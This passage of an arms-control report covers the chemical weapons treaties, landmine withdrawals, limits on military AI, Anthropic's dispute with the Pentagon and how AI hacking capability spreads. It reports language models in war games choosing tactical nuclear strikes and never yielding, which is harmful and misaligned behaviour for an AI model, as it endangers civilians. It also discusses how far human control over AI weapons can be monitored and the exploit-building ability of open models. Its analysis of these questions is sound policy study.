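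The members of the 1925 Geneva Protocol "agree to be bound as between themselves", which makes the Protocol a contract. If one side in a war breaks it, the other may reply with the same weapons. It also does not protect a colony, a rebel group or a state that has not joined. Many governments said so when they joined, reserving the right to use gas against non-members and against any enemy that used it first. The wording and the reservations together made the Protocol an agreement on no first use, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Geneva Protocol*. The Protocol includes no inspections. The guide lists 23 countries that still hold reservations, among them China, India, Israel, Syria and the United States. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly's *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* called on such states to withdraw them.

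### Who used gas after 1925

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. It had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1928, and Ethiopia had joined thirteen days before the invasion. When an Ethiopian offensive began to succeed that December, Italian aircraft dropped tear gas and then sulphur mustard, which burns the skin and lungs. Many Ethiopian soldiers were barefoot or wore sandals. Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, cite a US military bulletin that counted 4,336 mustard bombs, and a Soviet estimate that chemical weapons caused 15,000 of Ethiopia's 50,000 casualties. They warn that probably nobody will ever establish accurate figures.

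Italy argued that the Protocol allowed it to use gas in response to Ethiopian war crimes, such as firing expanding bullets. Emperor Haile Selassie appealed to the League of Nations in person, but the League decided by consensus, and Britain and France saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany. Italy did not admit using the gas until 1996.

Japan used chemical weapons in China from 1937, including extensively at the battle of Changde in 1943. This did not break a treaty obligation, because Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it. The United States had not ratified it before the war either, as *Primary Documents*, an online introduction to the Protocol, notes.

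The main European armies did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, although both sides had it. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied policy, concludes that Allied use was always going to depend on whether the enemy used it first. The EU consortium attributes this restraint to a balance of terror, civil defence preparations and other factors. Italy and Japan fit this explanation well. Both used gas against opponents who had little or none, and neither adopted it as a method of war against Britain or the United States.

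Price (1995) asks in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* why gas, out of countless new weapons, acquired a moral stigma. Deterrence alone does not explain this, since states also feared retaliation for bombing cities and bombed them anyway. A shared belief that gas was exceptional may have helped each side treat its first use as a threshold worth watching. Even so, the rule against using gas depended partly on the freedom to make it, because stockpiles deterred attacks and countries without them had much less protection.

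The pattern continued after 1945. Observers reported some 40 chemical attacks by Egypt during its intervention in Yemen's civil war between 1962 and 1970. Iraq began using gas against Iran in 1982 or earlier, and used it regularly in its operations from late 1983. *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, describes the scale as unseen since the First World War. Iraq was also the first state to use nerve agents in combat. Iraq was a party to the Protocol, and its reservation did not excuse it, since there is no good evidence that Iran used gas.

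Iraq also attacked its own Kurdish population, killing more than 5,000 civilians in the town of Halabja in March 1988. UN investigators confirmed the use of gas in the war, and the Security Council condemned it. Neither step stopped Iraq, which continued its operations against the Kurds even after the ceasefire with Iran.

American leaders refrained from using nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, against enemies that could not have retaliated with their own. The norm against gas did not prevent its use in comparable circumstances in Ethiopia, China and Iran. The norm still had some value, since most armies in most wars after 1925 did not use gas, including many that could have done so safely. But a government without gas of its own would have taken a serious risk by relying on its enemies to obey the Protocol.

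### Why states banned making the weapons

A ban on use alone gave states a reason to arm. By the 1970s and 1980s, about 25 states were developing chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Weapons*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The United States and the Soviet Union together may have held more than 150,000 tonnes of chemical agent. A ban on production can remove the motive for such stockpiles, but only if members believe that others are complying.

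Governments agreed to ban biological weapons first because they had less to lose by giving them up. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, when many officers doubted that germs, which act slowly and may infect the attacker's own troops, would be much use in battle. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons.

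Banning chemical weapons took another two decades. Trager (2022) argues in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that both treaties were relatively easy to agree because some powerful countries thought they had better weapons available. Militaries valued chemical weapons more than biological ones, which he says is why only the chemical treaty includes monitoring. Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran added urgency, and in January 1989 governments met in Paris to reaffirm the Protocol. Four years later they opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature, and it has been in force since 1997.

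Members of the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention undertake "never under any circumstances" to possess these weapons. They may not reply in kind even if an enemy violates the ban, which closes the main gap in the Geneva Protocol. Most governments with reservations to the Protocol have since withdrawn them to avoid contradicting the conventions.

Trager's explanation is a problem for proposals to copy these treaties for frontier AI, because giving up frontier AI would be a much greater loss to governments than giving up biological weapons was.

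### Telling peaceful work from weapons work

Both conventions define a weapon by its purpose, because a ban on dangerous materials would also block their legitimate uses. Factories use chlorine to purify water, and laboratories need live anthrax to test vaccines. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. Zanders traces it to League of Nations technical committees that took up the questions left open in 1925.

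The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all toxic chemicals unless they are meant for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical attack, and their types and quantities fit those purposes. Since the definition does not depend on a list, it covers chemicals not yet invented.

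A definition based on purpose is hard to enforce without evidence of intent. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses this with three lists of chemicals for inspectors to track. The strictest list covers nerve agents and other substances with almost no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Members must declare relevant factories and open them to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A member may also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, although none has ever done so.

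The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states, including Russia and the United States, can veto any action. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats. A small laboratory can quickly grow, and quickly destroy, a dangerous quantity of bacteria.

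The Soviet Union helped create the biological weapons treaty and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the 1970s that officially made medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Defectors described it to British and American intelligence from 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

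In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The Geneva Protocol did not apply because nobody had used a biological weapon. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did forbid the plant's work, but it gave other members no right to inspect the plant.

Trager still thinks the convention reduced the danger, because scientists cannot openly admit to working on biological weapons. He concedes that nobody can know how many such weapons states would have built without it. Secrecy hampers a weapons programme, which cannot recruit, publish or train as freely as a legal one. The Soviet Union, a large state, was able to run its programme despite these limits.

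Bans on production can also affect people who aren't bound by any treaty, because member states must criminalise the weapons in domestic law. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, planned to make 80 tonnes of sarin, a nerve agent. The EU consortium reports that its chemists made high-quality sarin in the laboratory but lacked the engineering skills to run a factory. The cult's attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed 13 people. The chemical treaty was not yet in force, so the main obstacle to a larger attack was the difficulty of production. Someone who has copied an AI model's weights faces no comparable manufacturing step.

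The general purpose criterion is also harder to apply to software. An inspector who finds several tonnes of sarin can reject the claim that it is for testing gas masks, because testing requires much less, but cannot use quantity to judge the purpose of a model that finds software flaws.

### Syria and the record up to 2026

The inspectors had their hardest test in Syria. In August 2013 the government's forces attacked an area outside Damascus with sarin and killed more than 1,400 people (*Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*, Arms Control Today). Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad accepted a plan negotiated by the United States and Russia. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared its stockpile. Koblentz writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (2026) that the OPCW had verified the destruction of the declared weapons by 2014,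 but that Assad kept using chemical weapons.

Assad's forces often used chlorine, which they could obtain legally, but they also used sarin. They appear to have stopped after April 2018, when the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical sites. Assad was also winning the war by then, so the strikes may not be the reason.

Formal enforcement was slow. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The organisation's investigators have attributed six attacks to Assad's forces in five reports, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. The latest report, issued in January 2026, covers an attack in October 2016.

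Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors see what he had hidden. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Syrian teams working with the OPCW had located more than 70 undeclared rockets and bombs, as well as ingredients for sarin. Russia's delegate to the Security Council questioned how fast the OPCW was assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

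Syria regained its OPCW voting rights in July (Euronews, *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights, citing 'significant change in circumstances'*, 2026). The OPCW's head told members that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that anyone will ever produce a completely accurate list (Arms Control Today, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

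The inspections still removed most of a large arsenal in the middle of a civil war, and Assad never used gas on the scale that Iraq had, so it would be too harsh to call them a failure. But inspectors are much better at verifying the destruction of weapons that a government declares than at finding those it conceals, which in this case required a change of government.

The record on chemical weapons is mixed. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, completing the destruction of all stockpiles declared by OPCW members. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) called this a great success. But OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) expressed great concern about a growing number of alleged chemical attacks around the world.

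Ukraine has repeatedly accused Russia of firing tear gas grenades at its troops, more often since late 2023. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. In May 2025 the United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denied. Koblentz reported in October 2026 that the United States, long a major supporter of the OPCW's work, had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

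### Withdrawals from the landmine and cluster munition treaties

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions does the same for bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives. Campaigners won support for both treaties by showing that mines and unexploded cluster munitions keep killing civilians for years after a war. Russia, the United States and China joined neither treaty, and states that did join can openly leave.

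Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. Later that month, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty too. They said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their armies needed more freedom to choose how to defend their territory. In April, Finland announced that it also planned to withdraw. The three Baltic states left the mine treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five promised to keep following the laws of war on protecting civilians.

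Ukraine's position was different because the mine treaty does not let a member's withdrawal take effect while that member is fighting a war. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step the text does not provide for.

These governments had accepted a ban on making mines as well as using them, but they withdrew when they came to fear a Russian invasion. Russia had never accepted the ban and was laying mines across Ukraine. A Brazilian admiral had warned the Geneva conference in 1925 that a powerful state outside an agreement would put its members in a position of dangerous inequality. Withdrawal was not inevitable, since Norway also borders Russia and kept the ban.

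None of the five countries left the chemical or biological conventions, although Russia's history with both kinds of weapon might have worried them too. They most likely left only the landmine treaty because mines are useful for slowing an invading army along a land border. This supports Trager's view that states find it easier to give up weapons they don't think they need.

The ban on making mines still had some effect after the governments changed their minds. Finland destroyed more than a million mines after it joined the treaty in 2012, so it has to make or buy new ones before it can lay them. Members must also give six months' notice before withdrawing. A government that has only promised not to use a weapon can break that promise immediately, with stocks it already holds.

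### How Americans rank six kinds of weapon

Public attitudes towards these weapons differ in ways that partly match the treaties. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, compared them with a conjoint experiment, a survey that randomly varies several features of each option to estimate the effect of each feature. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia, and that the US military was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian factory that made weapons for warships.

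Each respondent saw ten pairs of possible strikes, rated every strike on a five-point scale and chose one from each pair. A strike could be cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear. It had either a 65 or a 95 percent chance of success and would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

Respondents liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. With casualties and the chance of success held equal, approval was 0.24 points lower for strikes with cluster munitions than for conventional strikes, 0.73 points lower for chemical weapons, 0.76 for biological and 0.91 for nuclear. The lead of cyber over conventional attacks in these ratings was small enough to be due to chance, though respondents showed a significant preference for cyber attacks overall.

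The paper concludes that casualties mattered most, and 71 percent of respondents called them very important, compared with 58 percent for the type of weapon. The ratings support this conclusion less clearly. Raising the death toll from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered a strike's rating by 0.57 points, less than switching from conventional to chemical weapons did. People may care more about the type of weapon than they realise.

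Fear of retaliation does not explain the order. About 87 percent of respondents expected China to launch a significant counterattack after a conventional attack, and nearly the same share expected one after a chemical attack. Respondents thought cluster munitions were the most likely to provoke a response, yet they were relatively willing to use them. More than two-thirds strongly supported banning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but less than a third strongly supported banning cluster munitions. This is consistent with the cluster munition treaty constraining states less, although the survey covered Americans and so can't explain Lithuania's decision.

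The sample came from an online panel and did not fully represent the country. The order of the most hated weapons is also uncertain, because an earlier survey led by Michal Smetana found that Americans objected to chemical weapons more than nuclear ones. The large gap between these three kinds of weapon and the rest is more certain.

The ranking of cyber attacks matters most for rules on the use of AI, because a model that finds software flaws would help with the kind of attack that these respondents minded least, and no treaty bans such attacks. Allison and colleagues consider the prospects for cyber arms control particularly bleak, partly for this reason. They add that lethal cyber attacks could change people's minds, but so far few have caused physical harm.

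## Limits on military uses of AI

Treaties ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines. Most proposals for military AI would instead reserve certain decisions for people, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon or fire at a target. These proposals are meant to create norms for how AI is used, and none of them would stop anyone from building a more capable model.

### Human control over nuclear launches

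Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China and Russia had not.

Neither president gave up much by making the statement, since neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. The statement did not define human control or provide a way to verify it. It is therefore weak evidence of what either country would do if keeping a person in charge became a military disadvantage.

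Later steps have been modest. In December 2024 the US Congress included a similar principle in its annual defence law, which calls for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In late 2025 most members of the UN General Assembly supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but several nuclear-armed states voted against it. In February 2026, 35 countries endorsed a declaration on the responsible use of military AI at a summit in Spain, without the United States or China.

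The Lima statement also covers only the final decision, so AI could still interpret radar signals, estimate an enemy's intentions or recommend a response. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He had reasons to doubt the system, which was new and showed only a handful of missiles. An officer with a few minutes to assess advice from a fluent and usually accurate AI might find it harder to disagree.

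### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, studied what language models do when they make the decision themselves. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action that did not have to match it. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

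In 95 percent of Payne's 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. About three quarters of the games escalated to threats of much larger strategic strikes, though all-out nuclear war was rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none gave in to its opponent. Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did not impede escalation.

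The models' training data presumably included many condemnations of nuclear war, but the games suggest that this is not enough to make a model treat the first nuclear strike as forbidden. That is a good reason not to assume that an AI adviser will follow the norm against striking first.

The 95 percent figure is a poor guide to what would happen in a real crisis. It comes from a small number of games with only three models, all of which have since been replaced. The results also depended heavily on the design of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no time limit but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Payne's models also didn't have to answer to voters or allies, or for civilian deaths, and fear of such consequences helped restrain real leaders.

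It is also hard to tell how much the results reflect the models rather than the rules, because no group of people played the same games for comparison. The models also acted as leaders, whereas the Lima statement would allow them only to advise. A test closer to that role would give human players an AI adviser in some games but not others, then compare how often they used nuclear weapons.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

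Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms, including blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In 2023 they told a group of experts to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument by the end of 2026, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

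Most of the rules in the group's 2025 drafts concerned use. Armed forces could not use an autonomous weapon that was inherently indiscriminate or otherwise unable to comply with the laws of war. They would have to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the weapons they did use, which might mean limiting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation.

Other provisions also covered development. States would review the legality of a new weapon while studying or developing it, test it under realistic conditions and try to reduce bias in its software. Designers might also have to include a way to deactivate it. These duties resemble safety engineering, and a government could meet all of them without slowing work on its autonomous weapons. The drafts put no limit on training the general-purpose models that such weapons might use.

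The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, with the talks on autonomous weapons as its main business. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed and openly critical account. The United States and Russia had already weakened the expert group's report in September, and Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's first day.

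A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the midpoint of the conference. But by Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text in diplomatic drafts. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which would have repeated the task the experts had just finished.

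The states that wanted a treaty kept making concessions through Friday night. They replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they offered to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three both phrases were gone. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain content and legal force. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

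Both countries have long argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. They are partly right, because a commander who uses any weapon to kill indiscriminately is already breaking the law. But existing law does not specify how much control a person must keep over a weapon that chooses its own targets, which was the main question the new rules were supposed to answer.

Supporters could now write a treaty elsewhere, as the campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions did. Such a treaty might influence states that stayed out, but it would begin without the most important military powers. It would also come under pressure in wartime. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so a drone that can finish an attack without its operator has an advantage.

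### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits on military AI by contract. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Most of the facts are undisputed and appear in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military version of Claude had looser terms than the commercial one. These terms allowed customers to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

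In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, exchanged draft wording for three months. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

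Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's abilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

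Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting off access within days. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

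### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement. The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it also opposed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it published some of the terms. Under those terms, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified systems.

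OpenAI's clause on weapons was narrower than Anthropic's because it depended on what existing rules required. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always require a person to approve each target. OpenAI answered that its contract fixed the relevant rules as they stood at signing, so later changes could not loosen them. It also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. In a leaked memo to his employees, Amodei called these protections "safety theater".

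The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers when Anthropic refused. A limit set by one company constrains a government only while that company offers something its competitors cannot or will not provide.

### Two courts and two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Officials had warned that Anthropic might use a "backdoor" to disable Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, they had largely abandoned that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Their remaining argument was that they could not trust the company.

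Lin's order permanently blocked the wider measures but left the Pentagon free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, disagreed. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed that AI models are unpredictable, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in the department's systems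 as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The two rulings concern different legal powers, so both can have effect. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's order forbids it to make contractors end unrelated business with Anthropic. The judges seem to disagree about the Constitution, however. According to Clearinghouse's summary of the Washington case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings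 for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The litigation is separate from the export-control order that the government issued against Anthropic in June.

### Who should decide permitted uses

The Pentagon's main argument is democratic. Voters elect a president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress makes the laws that bind them both, whereas nobody elected Amodei. The department also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, so it saw no need for a supplier to write those limits into a contract.

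The department also had a practical argument. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on that call in the middle of an attack. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military operations beyond its two restrictions.

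Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, but argued that it understood how its models fail and that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. Katsas and Rao also cited Claude's unpredictability, but as a reason to defer to the Pentagon. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for software that can do so much more with information about Americans, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

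Anthropic's best argument is about reliability, because manufacturers routinely tell customers what their products cannot safely do. But that argument applies to current models and will weaken if they improve, and the Pentagon can also test them itself. The argument about surveillance concerns what the law ought to be, and Congress has a much better claim than a company to decide that. Until Congress acts, though, "all lawful uses" leaves in place the gaps that worried Anthropic. The Pentagon's need for a dependable supplier is a good reason to choose a different one, but it is not a reason for a contractor to stop using Claude for its payroll.

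### Whether anyone would notice a violation

Anthropic could not have checked whether the Pentagon was keeping to the two limits, which Lin's order describes as purely contractual. It would probably have learned of a violation only if somebody told it. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The military version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not access the scores. These facts helped the company in court because they undermined the sabotage claim.

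OpenAI's arrangement could do better if its safeguards and security-cleared staff actually let the company see how the military uses its models. Even then, the company would have to recognise a forbidden use from partial information. A request to rank vehicles in a drone image by military importance looks the same whether an officer will study the ranking for an hour or software will pass it straight to a missile.

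Outsiders have even less evidence. They cannot tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person approved its target, and a software update can make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous without changing its appearance. The line between human and machine control may also be unclear. An officer who approves eighty recommendations an hour is formally in control, but has 45 seconds for each and may be approving whatever the system recommends.

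A military could log what the software recommended, what the operator saw and how long the operator took to decide, so that its own lawyers, inspectors or legislators could check whether human control was real. This makes a domestic rule easier to enforce than an international one, because no army is likely to show such logs to a rival. The Lima statement has the same problem, because neither China nor the United States can inspect how the other's leader would receive advice in a nuclear crisis.

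Surveillance can stay hidden for even longer because it leaves no wreckage. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. An agency that used AI for the analysis might need fewer people and so have fewer potential whistleblowers.

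## How AI capabilities spread despite restrictions

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Five months later, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, could build complete exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a computer) about as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone can download the Zhipu model, including people Anthropic would have turned away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites the developer's comparison in a report on Chinese AI.

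A capability can spread in four ways to people its first developer did not choose. Other developers can work out how to build a similar model, at a cost that falls every year. They can distil the first developer's model. Someone can steal the model's weights or the methods used to produce them. Or a developer can publish its model's weights, as the leading Chinese companies often do. These routes can combine, as when a company distils an American model, adds its own research and publishes the result.

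### How far open models lag

Epoch AI, a research group, measures the general gap between open-weight models and the leading models with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the comparisons.

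By this generous test, open models lagged by four months on average. The lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher. Even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot prepare for, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside services that run Chinese models for these tests may run them badly.

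Government testers have found similar lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI later judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as an American model from the previous December.

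In the most recent measurement, in October 2026, researchers at Epoch found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was as capable at hacking as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap widened again between June and October.

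UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the tests behind the institute's estimate. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. The institute puts less weight on the second result because it has few such networks. The networks also have no staff trying to stop an attack, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

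Average lags can hide large differences on the hardest tasks. In July the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, while the best American models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average. But Kimi K3 did complete the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already threaten a small, badly defended company.

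### What a $100 million training run costs later

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that training becomes 2.8 times more efficient each year, and assumes that hardware improvements let a dollar buy 1.4 times as much computation each year. At these rates, the cost of training a model that takes $100 million to train today would fall by a factor of 2.8 each year from efficiency gains alone, or 3.92 (2.8 × 1.4) with cheaper hardware included.

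| Time | Better methods only | Better methods and cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 million | $100 million |
| After one year | $35.7 million | $25.5 million |
| After two years | $12.8 million | $6.5 million |
| After three years | $4.6 million | $1.7 million |

On these assumptions, a project that only a very rich company can afford today would be within reach of a small startup in three years. But the assumed rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain and somewhat old. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which used data up to 2023, estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. After three years, better methods alone would bring the cost down to $17 million at the slow end of that range and less than $1 million at the fast end.

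The calculation leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. It also assumes that the imitator knows the better methods, which leading companies increasingly keep secret, and can buy chips at the market price, which many Chinese companies cannot. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the cost of training a model to a given level of hacking skill may fall at a different rate. But an imitator can save money by distilling a stronger model or starting from published weights.

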